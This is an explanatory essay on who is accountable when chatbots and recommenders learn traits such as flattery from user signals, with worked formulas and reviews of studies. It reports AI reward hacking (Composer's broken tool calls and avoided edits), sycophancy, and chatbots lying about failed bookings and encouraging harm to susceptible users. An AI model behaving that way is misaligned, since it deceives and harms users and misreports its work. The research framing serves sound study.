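# Who is accountable when an AI system's behaviour is shaped by what its users reward

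## What it means to train a system on its users' behaviour

Companies train many everyday AI systems partly on their users' behaviour. A video company records which clips viewers finish, and a chatbot company records which replies get a thumbs-up. The companies then use these records to train the software to get more of the same response. Sometimes the software also picks up traits that nobody asked for. A chatbot can learn to flatter people, for example, even though no user requested it and no engineer programmed it to, and it is then unclear who should be accountable.

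### Recommender systems and chatbots

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, such as the posts in a social media feed or the videos in a queue, usually by predicting how the user will respond. X, formerly Twitter, released code for its feed in January 2026, and the trade publication PPC Land described how it works. The model uses a user's history to estimate the probability of 15 actions the user might take in response to a post, including liking it, replying to it, lingering on it or following its author, as well as muting, blocking or reporting the author. The feed then ranks posts by a weighted score that combines these probabilities.

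A chatbot's developer first trains a language model to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives such a model an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about executive orders, a deadline in a gambling law and the calendar. Later training, which can draw on users' behaviour, teaches the model to answer a question and stop. The developer is the company that trains the model, and the deployer is the company that offers it to users, sometimes after further training of its own. OpenAI is both the developer and the deployer of ChatGPT.

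A user signal is any recorded user action that a company can use in training. *Feedback + Control*, a chapter of Google PAIR's design guidebook, distinguishes explicit from implicit feedback. Explicit feedback is a user's deliberate comment on an output, such as a rating or a thumbs-up. Implicit feedback is data about behaviour from the product's logs, such as time spent and return visits. Engagement is the general term for this kind of measured use, including clicks, session length and daily return.

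Explicit signals are fairly easy to read, but there are few of them. Users of Meta's AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply to attach a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand gets one. Implicit signals are plentiful, because every user leaves them, but much harder to interpret. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes Meta's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where one signal was whether the user carried on within ten minutes of a reply. A person might carry on because the reply was charming or because it was wrong and needed correcting. Google PAIR makes the same point about recommenders, where someone may touch an item only to dismiss it, and adds that users do not always know that their actions count as feedback.

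Even users' written replies are only sometimes useful as training material. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) searched two collections of chatbot logs for follow-up messages that revealed what the user thought of the previous answer. Training on the content of those messages helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones.

Companies care most about return visits, but these are also the hardest signal to trace to any single output. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026), a study of a recommender, found that users came back about 2.7 hours sooner, at the median, after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. The finding is observational, and people who stay long may simply be people who like the app. Han and colleagues chose the heart partly because it correlated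 with retention, so it served as a proxy for coming back, which was itself a proxy for being well served. When the share of a new user's replies that got a heart was ten percentage points higher on the first day, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher.

### Objectives, rewards and proxies

The training objective is the quantity that training pushes a system to increase. It is usually a weighted sum of several reward signals, a reward signal being one score that an output receives during training:

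$$R = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2 + \dots + w_n r_n$$

One $r$ might score whether an answer is correct, another whether it is safe, another whether users like it. The weights $w$ set how much each score counts. A recommender like X's uses a sum of the same form, but its model is trained to predict what users will do, and the weighted sum is used afterwards to choose what to show them.

A chatbot produces too many trial answers in training for people to score them all. Developers therefore build a reward model, which learns from human judgements or user signals to predict how an output would score. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a chatbot is trained to produce outputs that score highly on a reward model built from human judgements. The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes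 how OpenAI built InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People first wrote good answers for the model to imitate. They then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and the reward model learned to give the preferred answers higher scores. The gap between two answers' scores determines the predicted chance that a person would prefer the higher-scoring one, which is about 73% for a gap of one point. In the last step, the language model wrote answers, the reward model scored them, and an algorithm adjusted the language model to produce higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its behaviour at the start of this step.

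The score is a measurable proxy for what the developer wants. Suppose a driving school pays its instructors based on how pleased pupils say they are at the end of each lesson. At first this works, because rude and disorganised instructors earn less. Then instructors who skip motorways and parallel parking start to get the best marks because their lessons are more pleasant, and more pupils fail the test. This happens even though the pupils rate their lessons honestly and the school never tells anyone to skip parking.

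Lambert connects this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In Lambert's account, quality usually rises with the score during RLHF, peaks, and then declines while the score keeps climbing. The model does get better at what the score measures, but the score is an imperfect measure of quality. Knowing this doesn't tell a developer in advance when quality will peak.

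Emergent behaviour is a stable tendency that training produced although nobody specified it. When Han and colleagues gave hearts a large weight in training the Meta chatbot, the share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and in some conversations the chatbot said goodbye turn after turn to a user who had not left. Neither Meta nor the users who tapped hearts wanted this. The team found the cause in its training data. Users tend to leave a heart when they are ending a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests, is a more serious example. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* gave it as the reason for withdrawing a ChatGPT update in April 2025.

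### Paid raters and users

About 40 contractors, not users, ranked answers for InstructGPT. OpenAI hired them after a screening test and gave them detailed written instructions for each task, and researchers answered their questions in a shared chat room. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the method fitted the model to the preferences of a specific group, mostly these labellers and the researchers themselves, and that a labeller who only reads a prompt can misjudge what its writer wanted.

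Han and colleagues go to users directly because, they argue, hired raters apply guidelines that someone else wrote and are a poor substitute for a vast public with its own goals. This is a fair complaint, but written guidelines let a company tell raters that declining a dangerous request deserves a high mark. Users seldom put a heart on a refusal, and the reward model trained on hearts sometimes gave refusals lower scores even when refusing was right. The team tried to filter such cases out of the data, gained little, and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the lower scores.

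A company can also correct a rater who has misread the instructions, or stop hiring that person. A user who taps a heart has read no instructions and does it for private reasons, such as to be polite or to end a chat. Researchers and users both shaped this reward signal, although Han and colleagues describe it as "defined by users, not by researchers". Researchers chose the heart over the other available signals, raised its share of the training examples from about 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, and set its weight. Users gave the heart its meaning, but unless they had gone looking, they did not know that anyone would train on it or for what purpose.

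In practice, companies mix the two sources. Nie and colleagues took most of their reward from trained annotators, whose data quality they could control, and used predicted user signals as a supplement. But the annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta tested each new model on live users for a week to see whether engagement rose. Users' behaviour therefore steered the system even though annotators provided most of the scores.

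If a system learns a bad trait from paid raters, an investigator can ask for the raters' instructions and find out who wrote them. No such instructions exist when a system learns from users' heart reactions, minutes of use or return visits, which is why accountability is disputed much more for these systems than for those that learn from hired staff.

### Accountability, moral responsibility and liability

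Most academic writing on accountability in AI starts from the political scientist Mark Bovens's 2007 definition, which *Unraveling the Nuances of AI Accountability* (2024) quotes in full. He defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, gives a plainer version, in which the forum can request information, discuss it with the actor and impose a sanction. The forum may be a court, a regulator or, in a weaker sense, a newspaper. *LAAF* (2026), a proposed accountability framework for applications of language models, warns against treating accountability as a synonym for transparency. A company could publish its whole training objective without having to explain itself to anyone. Publication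 still helps a forum ask better questions, which is the reasoning behind the reward report, a proposed living document that records what a learning system optimises, why, and how that changes.

Moral responsibility means deserving blame. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the philosopher Joel Feinberg's test, under which a person is to blame for a harm if they caused it through faulty action. Some philosophers argue that harms can occur for which no one meets the usual conditions for blame, and they call this a responsibility gap.

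Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or pay a penalty. In US law, Section 230 is the 1996 statute that protects online services from claims that treat them as the publisher of what others post. A design defect is a flaw in a product's design, as opposed to a fault in making one unit of it.

It is more useful here to separate responsibility, liability and accountability than to place the first two under accountability, as *Establishing and Evaluating Trustworthy AI* (2024) does, because a party can bear one without the others. Suppose a delivery driver glances at his phone and hits a cyclist. The driver is to blame. His employer is not, because it trained him well and forbade phones at the wheel, but it will usually be liable to the cyclist because the law in many countries makes employers pay for their employees' carelessness at work. The firm's safety director did nothing wrong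 and owes the cyclist no money, but she is accountable, since she must explain the crash to an inspector and may lose her job over it. Cooper and colleagues observe that people often end up in her position because of their place in a hierarchy or their ability to give an explanation.

### Who might answer for a trait that nobody chose

By OpenAI's count, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. Suppose that millions of users of such a product each give a thumbs-up or stay for a longer session, meaning little or nothing by it. Engineers choose a formula that turns this behaviour into a reward. Managers see from test results that users like the new version, and approve the launch. The chatbot now flatters people, including some whom flattery harms. All these groups contributed to the trait, though none of them chose it. Feinberg's test requires causation and fault in the same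 person, but here many people contributed to the cause, and any fault has to be found in decisions that seemed reasonable when they were made.

Several parties could still be held accountable. Users are one, since the trait reflects what they rewarded, although no single user could see the combined feedback or change it. The developer chose the signals and their weights, and is best able to find out what effects they have. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) accepts something like this in calling it "ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly", which leaves open to whom the company would answer and with what consequences. If a separate company deploys the model, that company may have tuned it on its own customers' behaviour, and the developer may never have seen those signals.

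Individual members of staff, such as the engineer who proposed a weight or the manager who signed off a release, also made identifiable choices, but under incentives that others had set. *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report on recommender systems from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, points out that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Regulators normally hold others to account, but a regulator that had the power to ask what a system was optimising, and did not ask, may have to answer for that itself.

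## How user signals become a training objective, and who decides at each step

A company that trains a language model on its users' behaviour has to choose which signals to use, log and filter them, and fit a reward model to them. It then has to weight the reward model's score against other rewards, optimise the language model, test the result on live users and decide whether to launch. In a large company, different teams tend to handle different steps, each working from the previous team's output. Published accounts rarely name who made a decision, but several record the decision and what the people making it could have known.

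### Choosing the signals

Researchers on the training team often choose the signal themselves. Han and colleagues wanted one that was linked to retention, plentiful, and easy to read as positive or negative. A rise of ten percentage points in a new user's thumbs-up rate went with 5% higher odds of staying, compared with 8% for hearts. The researchers write that the choice often begins with "vibes" and that teams check it later, once they can look at a model trained on the signal. When choosing the signal, Han and colleagues didn't know whether the replies were the reason people returned, or whether returning benefited them.

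One early commercial example is Chai Research's app, on which people talk to characters that act as friends, mentors or fictional figures. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) explains that, to avoid the cost of paid annotators, the company labelled replies according to what users did next. One scheme counted a reply as good if the user carried on talking, another if the user did not press the button that asks for a different reply, and a third used star ratings. At each turn, a reward model trained on these labels scored four candidate replies from the unchanged language model, and the user saw the one with the highest score.

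Chai then gave different reward models to separate groups of new users for thirty days and compared the results with a group that had none. A model that predicted whether the user would continue the conversation made conversations 24% longer and raised retention by 12%. One that predicted whether the user would avoid pressing retry made conversations 4% longer but raised retention by 25%. A model that predicted both gave increases of 17% and 30%. The published paper is unfinished, with some figures still marked X, and the difference between 25% and 30% is within the margin of error. Even so, a manager who wanted longer conversations would have picked a different label from the same logs than one who wanted higher retention, and none of the labels measured whether the conversations were good for anyone.

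Newer research draws on behaviour that people would hardly think of as feedback. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) describes training an assistant to give higher rankings to whatever the customer bought. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) uses mouse movements and gaze to infer which of two answers a person preferred. The further a person read into an answer, the more likely they were to prefer it.

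### Logging and filtering

Users can decide whether to let the company use their conversations, but this choice is limited. ChatGPT has a setting for this, but switching it off does not remove earlier chats that were already eligible, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026). *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that people read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some prompts contain sensitive personal information.

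A data team then decides which records to keep. For Meta's character chatbots, Nie and colleagues first removed material that failed privacy and safety checks, then pruned prompts that closely resembled one another. Finally, they adjusted the mixture so that opening turns made up at least 10% of the sample, because first impressions matter, and no single character supplied more than 3% of the conversations. These limits determine how much each user's behaviour counts. For example, a fan of a very popular character has less influence on the model than a fan of an obscure one.

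The privacy checks protect users by removing details that could identify them, but they also make it hard for an engineer who finds a worrying conversation in the training data to find out what happened to the person in it.

### Fitting a reward model

For a yes-or-no signal such as a thumbs-up, the usual choice is a logistic model. It gives each reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ a score $u(x,y)$, which can be any number, and converts the score into a probability:

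$$P(\text{thumbs-up} \mid x, y) = \sigma(u(x,y)) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-u(x,y)}}$$

A score of 0 means a 50% chance of a thumbs-up, a score of 2 means 88%, and a score of −2 means 12%. Training adjusts the scores until the model gives the highest possible probability to what users did.

Deciding which replies users disliked is difficult. Han and colleagues labelled a reply 1 if it got a heart and 0 if it did not, and nearly all replies go without one. Some of those replies were bad, but many were fine and the user just didn't react. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, describe this as a lack of definite negative examples. They also note that some replies are more likely than others to draw any reaction. Their method estimates and corrects for both effects, but even a perfect correction would only recover what users liked.

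For paired comparisons, where someone has picked the better of two replies, developers generally use the Bradley-Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Because only the gap between scores counts, adding 5 to the score of every reply in one conversation doesn't change the predictions, so the training doesn't make scores comparable between conversations. Nie and colleagues ran into this when they selected the prompts with the lowest average scores to find those their chatbot handled badly. They got four times too many role-play and romantic conversations, because longer conversations scored lower whatever their quality. They switched to selecting prompts whose candidate replies varied most in score.

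Engineers at this step can know both how well their reward model predicts user approval and how little that approval shows about whether a reply is true. Han and colleagues' reward model scored a reply that got a heart above one that did not about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in the rate of hearts in live tests. The team also found that the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it would probably help only with tone and style.

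### Weighting the rewards

OpenAI writes that a model's behaviour depends on which reward signals are chosen and how they are weighted. Its April 2025 update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Changing the weight of a signal can change the model's behaviour even when nothing about the users changes.

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a weak business plan. A frank reply scores 0.70 on the developer's main reward and 0.40 on predicted user approval. A flattering reply scores 0.50 and 0.80. If the developer gives approval a weight of $w$ and the main reward a weight of $1-w$, the totals are:

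$$R_{\text{frank}} = 0.70(1-w) + 0.40w = 0.70 - 0.30w$$

$$R_{\text{flattering}} = 0.50(1-w) + 0.80w = 0.50 + 0.30w$$

The frank reply has the higher total until $w$ reaches $1/3$, where the two are equal, and the flattering reply has the higher total beyond that. Users like flattery just as much at $w = 0.2$ as at $w = 0.4$, so the person who changed the weight caused the switch, possibly without knowing it. A team that sees only average scores over thousands of prompts would not notice the switch unless somebody had tested for flattery.

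Han and colleagues varied a weight of this kind in a real system by training three otherwise identical chatbots with different weights on hearts. They kept the weight on helpfulness at 0.7 and the weight on safety at 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the weights determined how much of the training went to each goal.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
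|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% rise meant about 28 more per 100,000 replies, while the helpfulness score fell by 16%. Both chatbots trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that was not. The team calls this habit of closing conversations reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a higher score by exploiting a flaw in the measure. They saw repeated goodbyes only at the highest weight and thought that a weight of 0.1 struck a healthy balance, although the share of replies containing "bye" had already nearly tripled at that weight. They suggest that later work count hearts only for replies that also score well on helpfulness.

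Facebook's 2018 ranking weights are an older case, unusually well documented because a whistleblower, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal papers. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, told the public that the company would favour posts that started conversations and "meaningful interactions between people". According to the internal papers, as Metz reported for CNN in 2021 in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, a like was worth 1 point, a reaction emoji or a plain reshare 5, a reply to an event invitation 15, and a "significant" comment 30. Facebook then multiplied the total by a factor based on how close the two people were, such as 0.3 for strangers.

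A comment counted as significant if it had at least five or so different words, so a furious comment scored as much as a kind one, and 30 times as much as a like. Staff settled on the first version of the scale in just over a month. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about which kinds of feedback they found meaningful, and ran experiments to see how likes and comments affected how much people later posted. A Facebook spokeswoman told CNN that the company had also tested several strengths of the scale on users before launch. The staff therefore had evidence about what people valued from friends and what kept them posting, but a researcher whom Metz interviewed pointed out that the surveys do not seem to have asked about the content of the posts.

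In November 2018 an internal Facebook memo reported that posts with more negative comments drew more clicks. The company cut the weight of the "angry" reaction to 1.5 points and, in 2020, to zero. Before the final cut, staff discussed with the communications department whether 0 or 0.5 would be more "externally defendable". By then the company openly treated the weight as a matter of policy, and communications staff had a say in it.

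Developers of some newer systems write down fewer of these decisions. X says in the documentation for its 2026 feed that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" and most rules of thumb. PPC Land argues that X can therefore truthfully deny having a rule against posts with links while its trained model ranks them lower. But someone still has to set the weights in X's final score.

### Optimising against the total

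Once the total reward is fixed, developers train the language model to raise it, less the penalty for drifting from its starting behaviour. Writing $\pi$ for the model in training and $\pi_0$ for the model at the start, they look for the $\pi$ that maximises:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[R(x,y)\big] - \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's replies. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives the exact solution:

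$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

The new probability of each reply is its starting probability multiplied by $e^{R/\beta}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose the frank and flattering replies are the only two possible, they start out equally likely, and $\beta = 0.1$. At $w = 0.2$, the frank reply's reward is 0.08 higher, so its odds become $e^{0.8}$ to 1 and it appears about 69% of the time. At $w = 0.4$, its reward is 0.04 lower and its share falls to about 40%. Users would experience this one-line change to a configuration file as a gradual change in the chatbot's character.

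Someone also has to choose the penalty strength. With $\beta = 0.02$, the same two weights give 98% and 12%, so a stronger penalty can hide a bad weight that a weaker one would make obvious. Real training only approximates the formula. Han and colleagues repeatedly generated four replies, kept the one that scored best and trained on it, with a penalty for drift.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) rearranges the same formula to calculate the reward from the trained model. In principle, an investigator with both models and the value of $\beta$ could work back from 40% to a gap of −0.04, if training had reached the optimum. But this would reveal only the total gap, which could come from a heavy weight on approval or from a main reward that undervalues frankness, and only the developer's records would show which.

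Nie and colleagues, also at Meta, decided against optimising directly on user signals. They found that users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question and save it for the final answer, so a model that predicts thumbs-up favours long answers over questions. Like hearts, thumbs-up also tend to come at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, and the team saw this as the same sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT. They used the predicted signals only to help choose which replies the chatbot should imitate. Two teams at one company made opposite choices about much the same kind of data, so a developer could decide not to train directly on users' reactions.

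Meta's team had its own failure with a reward model, in the twelfth version of its chatbot. The reward model trained on user traffic scored the new version's replies higher than the old version's 70.7% of the time, well above the usual range, while the one trained on internal traffic did so only 43.7% of the time. In the live test, users' depth of engagement was 2.9% lower with the new version. The chatbot had learned to score well on one reward model in ways that didn't work on people. The team now treats any such rate above 65% as a warning.

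### Testing on live users and launching

In a live test, or A/B test, a company assigns users at random to the new model or the old one and compares how they behave. In its week-long tests of the character chatbots, Meta typically gave each version 10% of traffic. It measured breadth, roughly how often people used the chatbot at all, and depth, how much they used it if they did. Because the assignment is random, data scientists can be confident about what caused a difference. But they learn only about the week of the test and the behaviour they chose to measure, and they usually report an average.

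Averages can hide serious harm. Suppose an update makes 98% of users a little better off, by 1 unit each, and 2% much worse off, by 10 units each. The mean effect is:

$$0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 10 = +0.78$$

If the system has ten million users, the update leaves 200,000 of them worse off but still looks like a clear success on average. The average would turn negative only if each of those people lost more than 49 units. An analyst who looked at the spread of results as well as the average would find them, if their losses appeared in the data.

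The harm may not appear in the ratings. A man in a manic episode might tell a chatbot that he is going to put his savings into an invention, and be so delighted when it calls the plan inspired that he gives it a thumbs-up. If everyone in the 2% who are harmed reacts as he does, the log shows a gain of 1 for every user, so the mean is +1, which is higher than the true figure. Further analysis of the ratings will not reveal the harm, because the people who suffered it reported that they were pleased. The company would have to learn of it some other way, such as by reading complaints, having experts read the conversations, or asking people again months later.

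Breaking results down by type of use can at least show which uses to examine more closely. When Han and colleagues did this, the biggest increases in hearts came from role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. People in these conversations may be lonely or upset, and a warm reply is not always a good one.

Whoever approves a launch sees a summary of all this. Meta's character chatbots had to pass automated safety checks and a review by testers who tried to provoke bad behaviour. Han and colleagues suggest using predicted hearts to block any release that users would like less, alongside checks on accuracy and safety. An approver can only consider what somebody measured, and teams several steps earlier in the process chose the signal, the filters and the weights.

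### Training that never stops

Some companies now run the whole cycle in hours. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its Composer model on how programmers respond to it. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that Cursor can release a new version as often as every five hours, after automated tests for regressions. In a live test, Composer's code was 2.3% more likely to survive in the user's project, and users sent 3.1% fewer dissatisfied messages.

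They also describe two cases of reward hacking. Composer often has to call a tool, for instance to read a file, and the engineers had been discarding examples in which it made the call incorrectly. This filter probably seemed harmless, but it meant that Composer never got a bad score for a broken call, so training taught it to make one whenever it was likely to fail at the task. The engineers fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. In the second case, the reward depended partly on the edits that Composer made, so it could avoid a bad score by asking a question instead of writing risky code. The engineers saw from monitoring that it was making fewer and fewer edits, and they changed the reward.

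Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such tricks easier to catch, because people trying to get work done will not tolerate them, and each attempt in effect becomes a bug report. The argument is persuasive for code, since programmers soon notice when it doesn't work, but much less so for flattery, which users may enjoy and reward.

Other researchers want to remove some of the steps. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) recommends that deployed models learn continually from their own conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a way to learn from users' follow-up messages without a reward model, so an investigator would have no separate scores or weights to examine. With *OpenClaw-RL* (2026), a personal assistant learns from its user's corrections and repeated requests while it is in use. If such an assistant learned to flatter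 its user, the user would have trained it to do so, probably without noticing, using a method that someone else had designed.

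## What experiments show about systems trained on user approval and engagement

In an unusually clean experiment with heart reactions at Meta, Han and colleagues changed one weight in the training objective and trained on real users' reactions, and the resulting chatbot kept saying goodbye. Unwanted goodbyes are only a nuisance, though, and the evidence on flattery, manipulation and the promotion of anger is patchier. Some researchers have studied what people reward, some have trained models on simulated users, and some have examined products already in use. Few of these studies establish both whether the training objective caused a trait and whether the developer could have foreseen it, which would help in deciding whether to hold the developer accountable.

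### What people reward

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023), a study by Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbots, found that human ratings favour agreement. The researchers took 15,000 pairs of replies from an Anthropic dataset in which raters had picked the better of the two. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as how truthful each reply was and how well it matched the user's views, and then fitted a logistic model to see which features predicted the raters' choices. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the strongest predictors. However, no feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%, and raters also favoured truthful replies.

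"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" used 266 misconceptions to compare replies that corrected the user with persuasive replies that agreed. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeing reply still won 45% of the time. Human raters also chose the explained correction less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Each agreeing reply was the best of 4,096 attempts, so the results show how ratings hold up against very persuasive flattery, not how often ordinary flattery wins.

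It is less clear whether these scores made Claude 2 more sycophantic. When Sharma and colleagues used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies were less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake. But during Claude 2's reinforcement learning, the model repeated users' mistakes more and increasingly adjusted its feedback on a piece of writing to whether the user liked it. Some of the reward model's training data also came from AI judgements. The people who rated the 15,000 pairs were talking to the model themselves, but they were hired to compare replies. The study therefore shows that ratings can reward flattery, but not whether ordinary users' signals do.

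Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training on ratings makes flattery more common. Let $p$ be the chance that a model agrees with a user's false belief before this training. Let $\Delta$ be the average score of its agreeing replies minus the average score of its correcting replies. With $\beta$ again the cost of drift, light training changes the chance of agreeing by about:

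$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\Delta}{\beta}$$

Suppose $\Delta = 0.04$ and $\beta = 0.1$. A model that starts by agreeing half the time ends up agreeing about 60% of the time, while one that starts at 1% gains less than half a percentage point. The same bias in the scores therefore increases agreement far more in a model that already agreed about half the time. With heavier training, the averages become less reliable because a few agreeing replies with extremely high scores can outweigh all the others.

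To find out how often $\Delta$ is positive, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief to each, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the top-scoring reply from increasingly large batches made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest, which may be why the results for Claude 2 were mixed. This is good evidence that scores affect behaviour, although the formula assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and the experiment selected among replies instead of retraining the model.

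They also conjecture that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt rates the reply, as with a thumbs-up button, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to like a reply that agrees with it. They did not test this, but if it is right, studies in which raters judge replies to other people's prompts understate the problem with user signals.

### Flattery that was there before

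A developer might reply that the model already flattered people before any feedback training, and some evidence supports this. Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in Claude 2 at the start of reinforcement learning. Perez and colleagues had reported in 2022 that large models agreed with users' stated opinions straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to continue text. Other researchers found the opposite.

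Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain much of the disagreement by separating two behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 saved versions of openly available models, ranging from pretrained models to finished releases. When the prompt included someone's claim that a wrong answer was right, every pretrained model shifted towards that answer. The shift was larger when the claim came from a professor than from a stranger who "gets these things wrong almost every time". After later training, the professor's claim mostly still had the larger effect.

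The tendency to give in when a user objects had a different origin. The researchers replied to correct answers with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Most of the pretrained models they could test rarely gave up their answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their low-confidence answers and between 6% and 52% of their highest-confidence ones. When the user named a wrong alternative, models that had been through later training switched to it 61% to 100% of the time.

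So later training taught these models to cave in, but not necessarily by rewarding approval. In the Tülu 3 family, the version that caved in most had only learned to imitate example answers, and training on preferences then made caving in less common. In the OLMo 2 family, caving in increased at every stage. Yao and colleagues say they can't tell which training ingredient was responsible. Their main tests also used fairly small models and recorded only the letter each model chose, so they provide little evidence about praise in a long, emotional conversation.

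These results weaken any claim that users' approval created sycophancy from nothing. They don't excuse the developer, who also chose the example answers and the reward. Sharma and colleagues point out that a reward model that strongly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out of Claude 2, but Claude 2 was still sycophantic after training.

### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that a chatbot can learn to manipulate users from their feedback, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Meta model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training and behaved well in nearly all their tests. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on these ratings, collected new conversations, and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped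 rising.

The experiment used four kinds of conversation. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and they liked being encouraged. In the second, users asked for a booking and could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users were undecided about something risky, such as trying smoking, and gave better ratings later if they did it and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked about politics in a way that revealed their opinions. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging drug use and violence, claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, leaving out the dangers of smoking, and agreeing with extreme political views.

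Most therapy users probably would not reward harmful advice, so the researchers had most of them reward good advice instead. Even when only 2% of users would rate a harmful reply well, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background. It encouraged those users to harm themselves or others while advising everyone else properly. It also did this when the 2% were not described as gullible.

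Williams and colleagues then tried to prevent the behaviour, with limited success:

- **Adding safety examples.** Even when these made up 75% of the training data, the chatbot remained harmful in therapy conversations. Its scores on standard safety tests improved, however, so it looked safer than it was.
- **Filtering out harmful conversations.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it judged harmful before each round of training. This often helped. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of making them, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather.

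Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, including some published by Sharma and colleagues, often showed no change after a model was trained on user feedback. When only 2% of the therapy users were susceptible, the trained model's scores were indistinguishable from the original model's.

In the simulation, the training objective almost certainly caused the harm. The researchers compared the same model before and after training, and got similar results with a different family of models. But they also created the simulated users and chose situations in which they expected trouble. They call the smoking type of conversation unrealistic, and they didn't run the experiment on real people because of the cost and the ethical problems. The experiment shows only that if even a few users reward harmful replies, a model can learn through training to identify and exploit them.

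In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) extended the approach from individual users to audiences. They had two small models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between pairs of these texts, and the researchers trained each model to write more like the winning texts. In one version of the training, the models also learned to predict the audience's reasons. GPT-4o then checked texts on 1,024 new products, candidates or news stories for deception and other problems.

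The abstract reports that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The absolute rates give a better idea of what happened. These are for the version that included the audience's reasons:

| Share of texts containing | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False product claims | 0.91% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
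| Populist rhetoric | 26.69% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | 1.66% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Encouragement of harmful behaviour | 1.60% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.37% |

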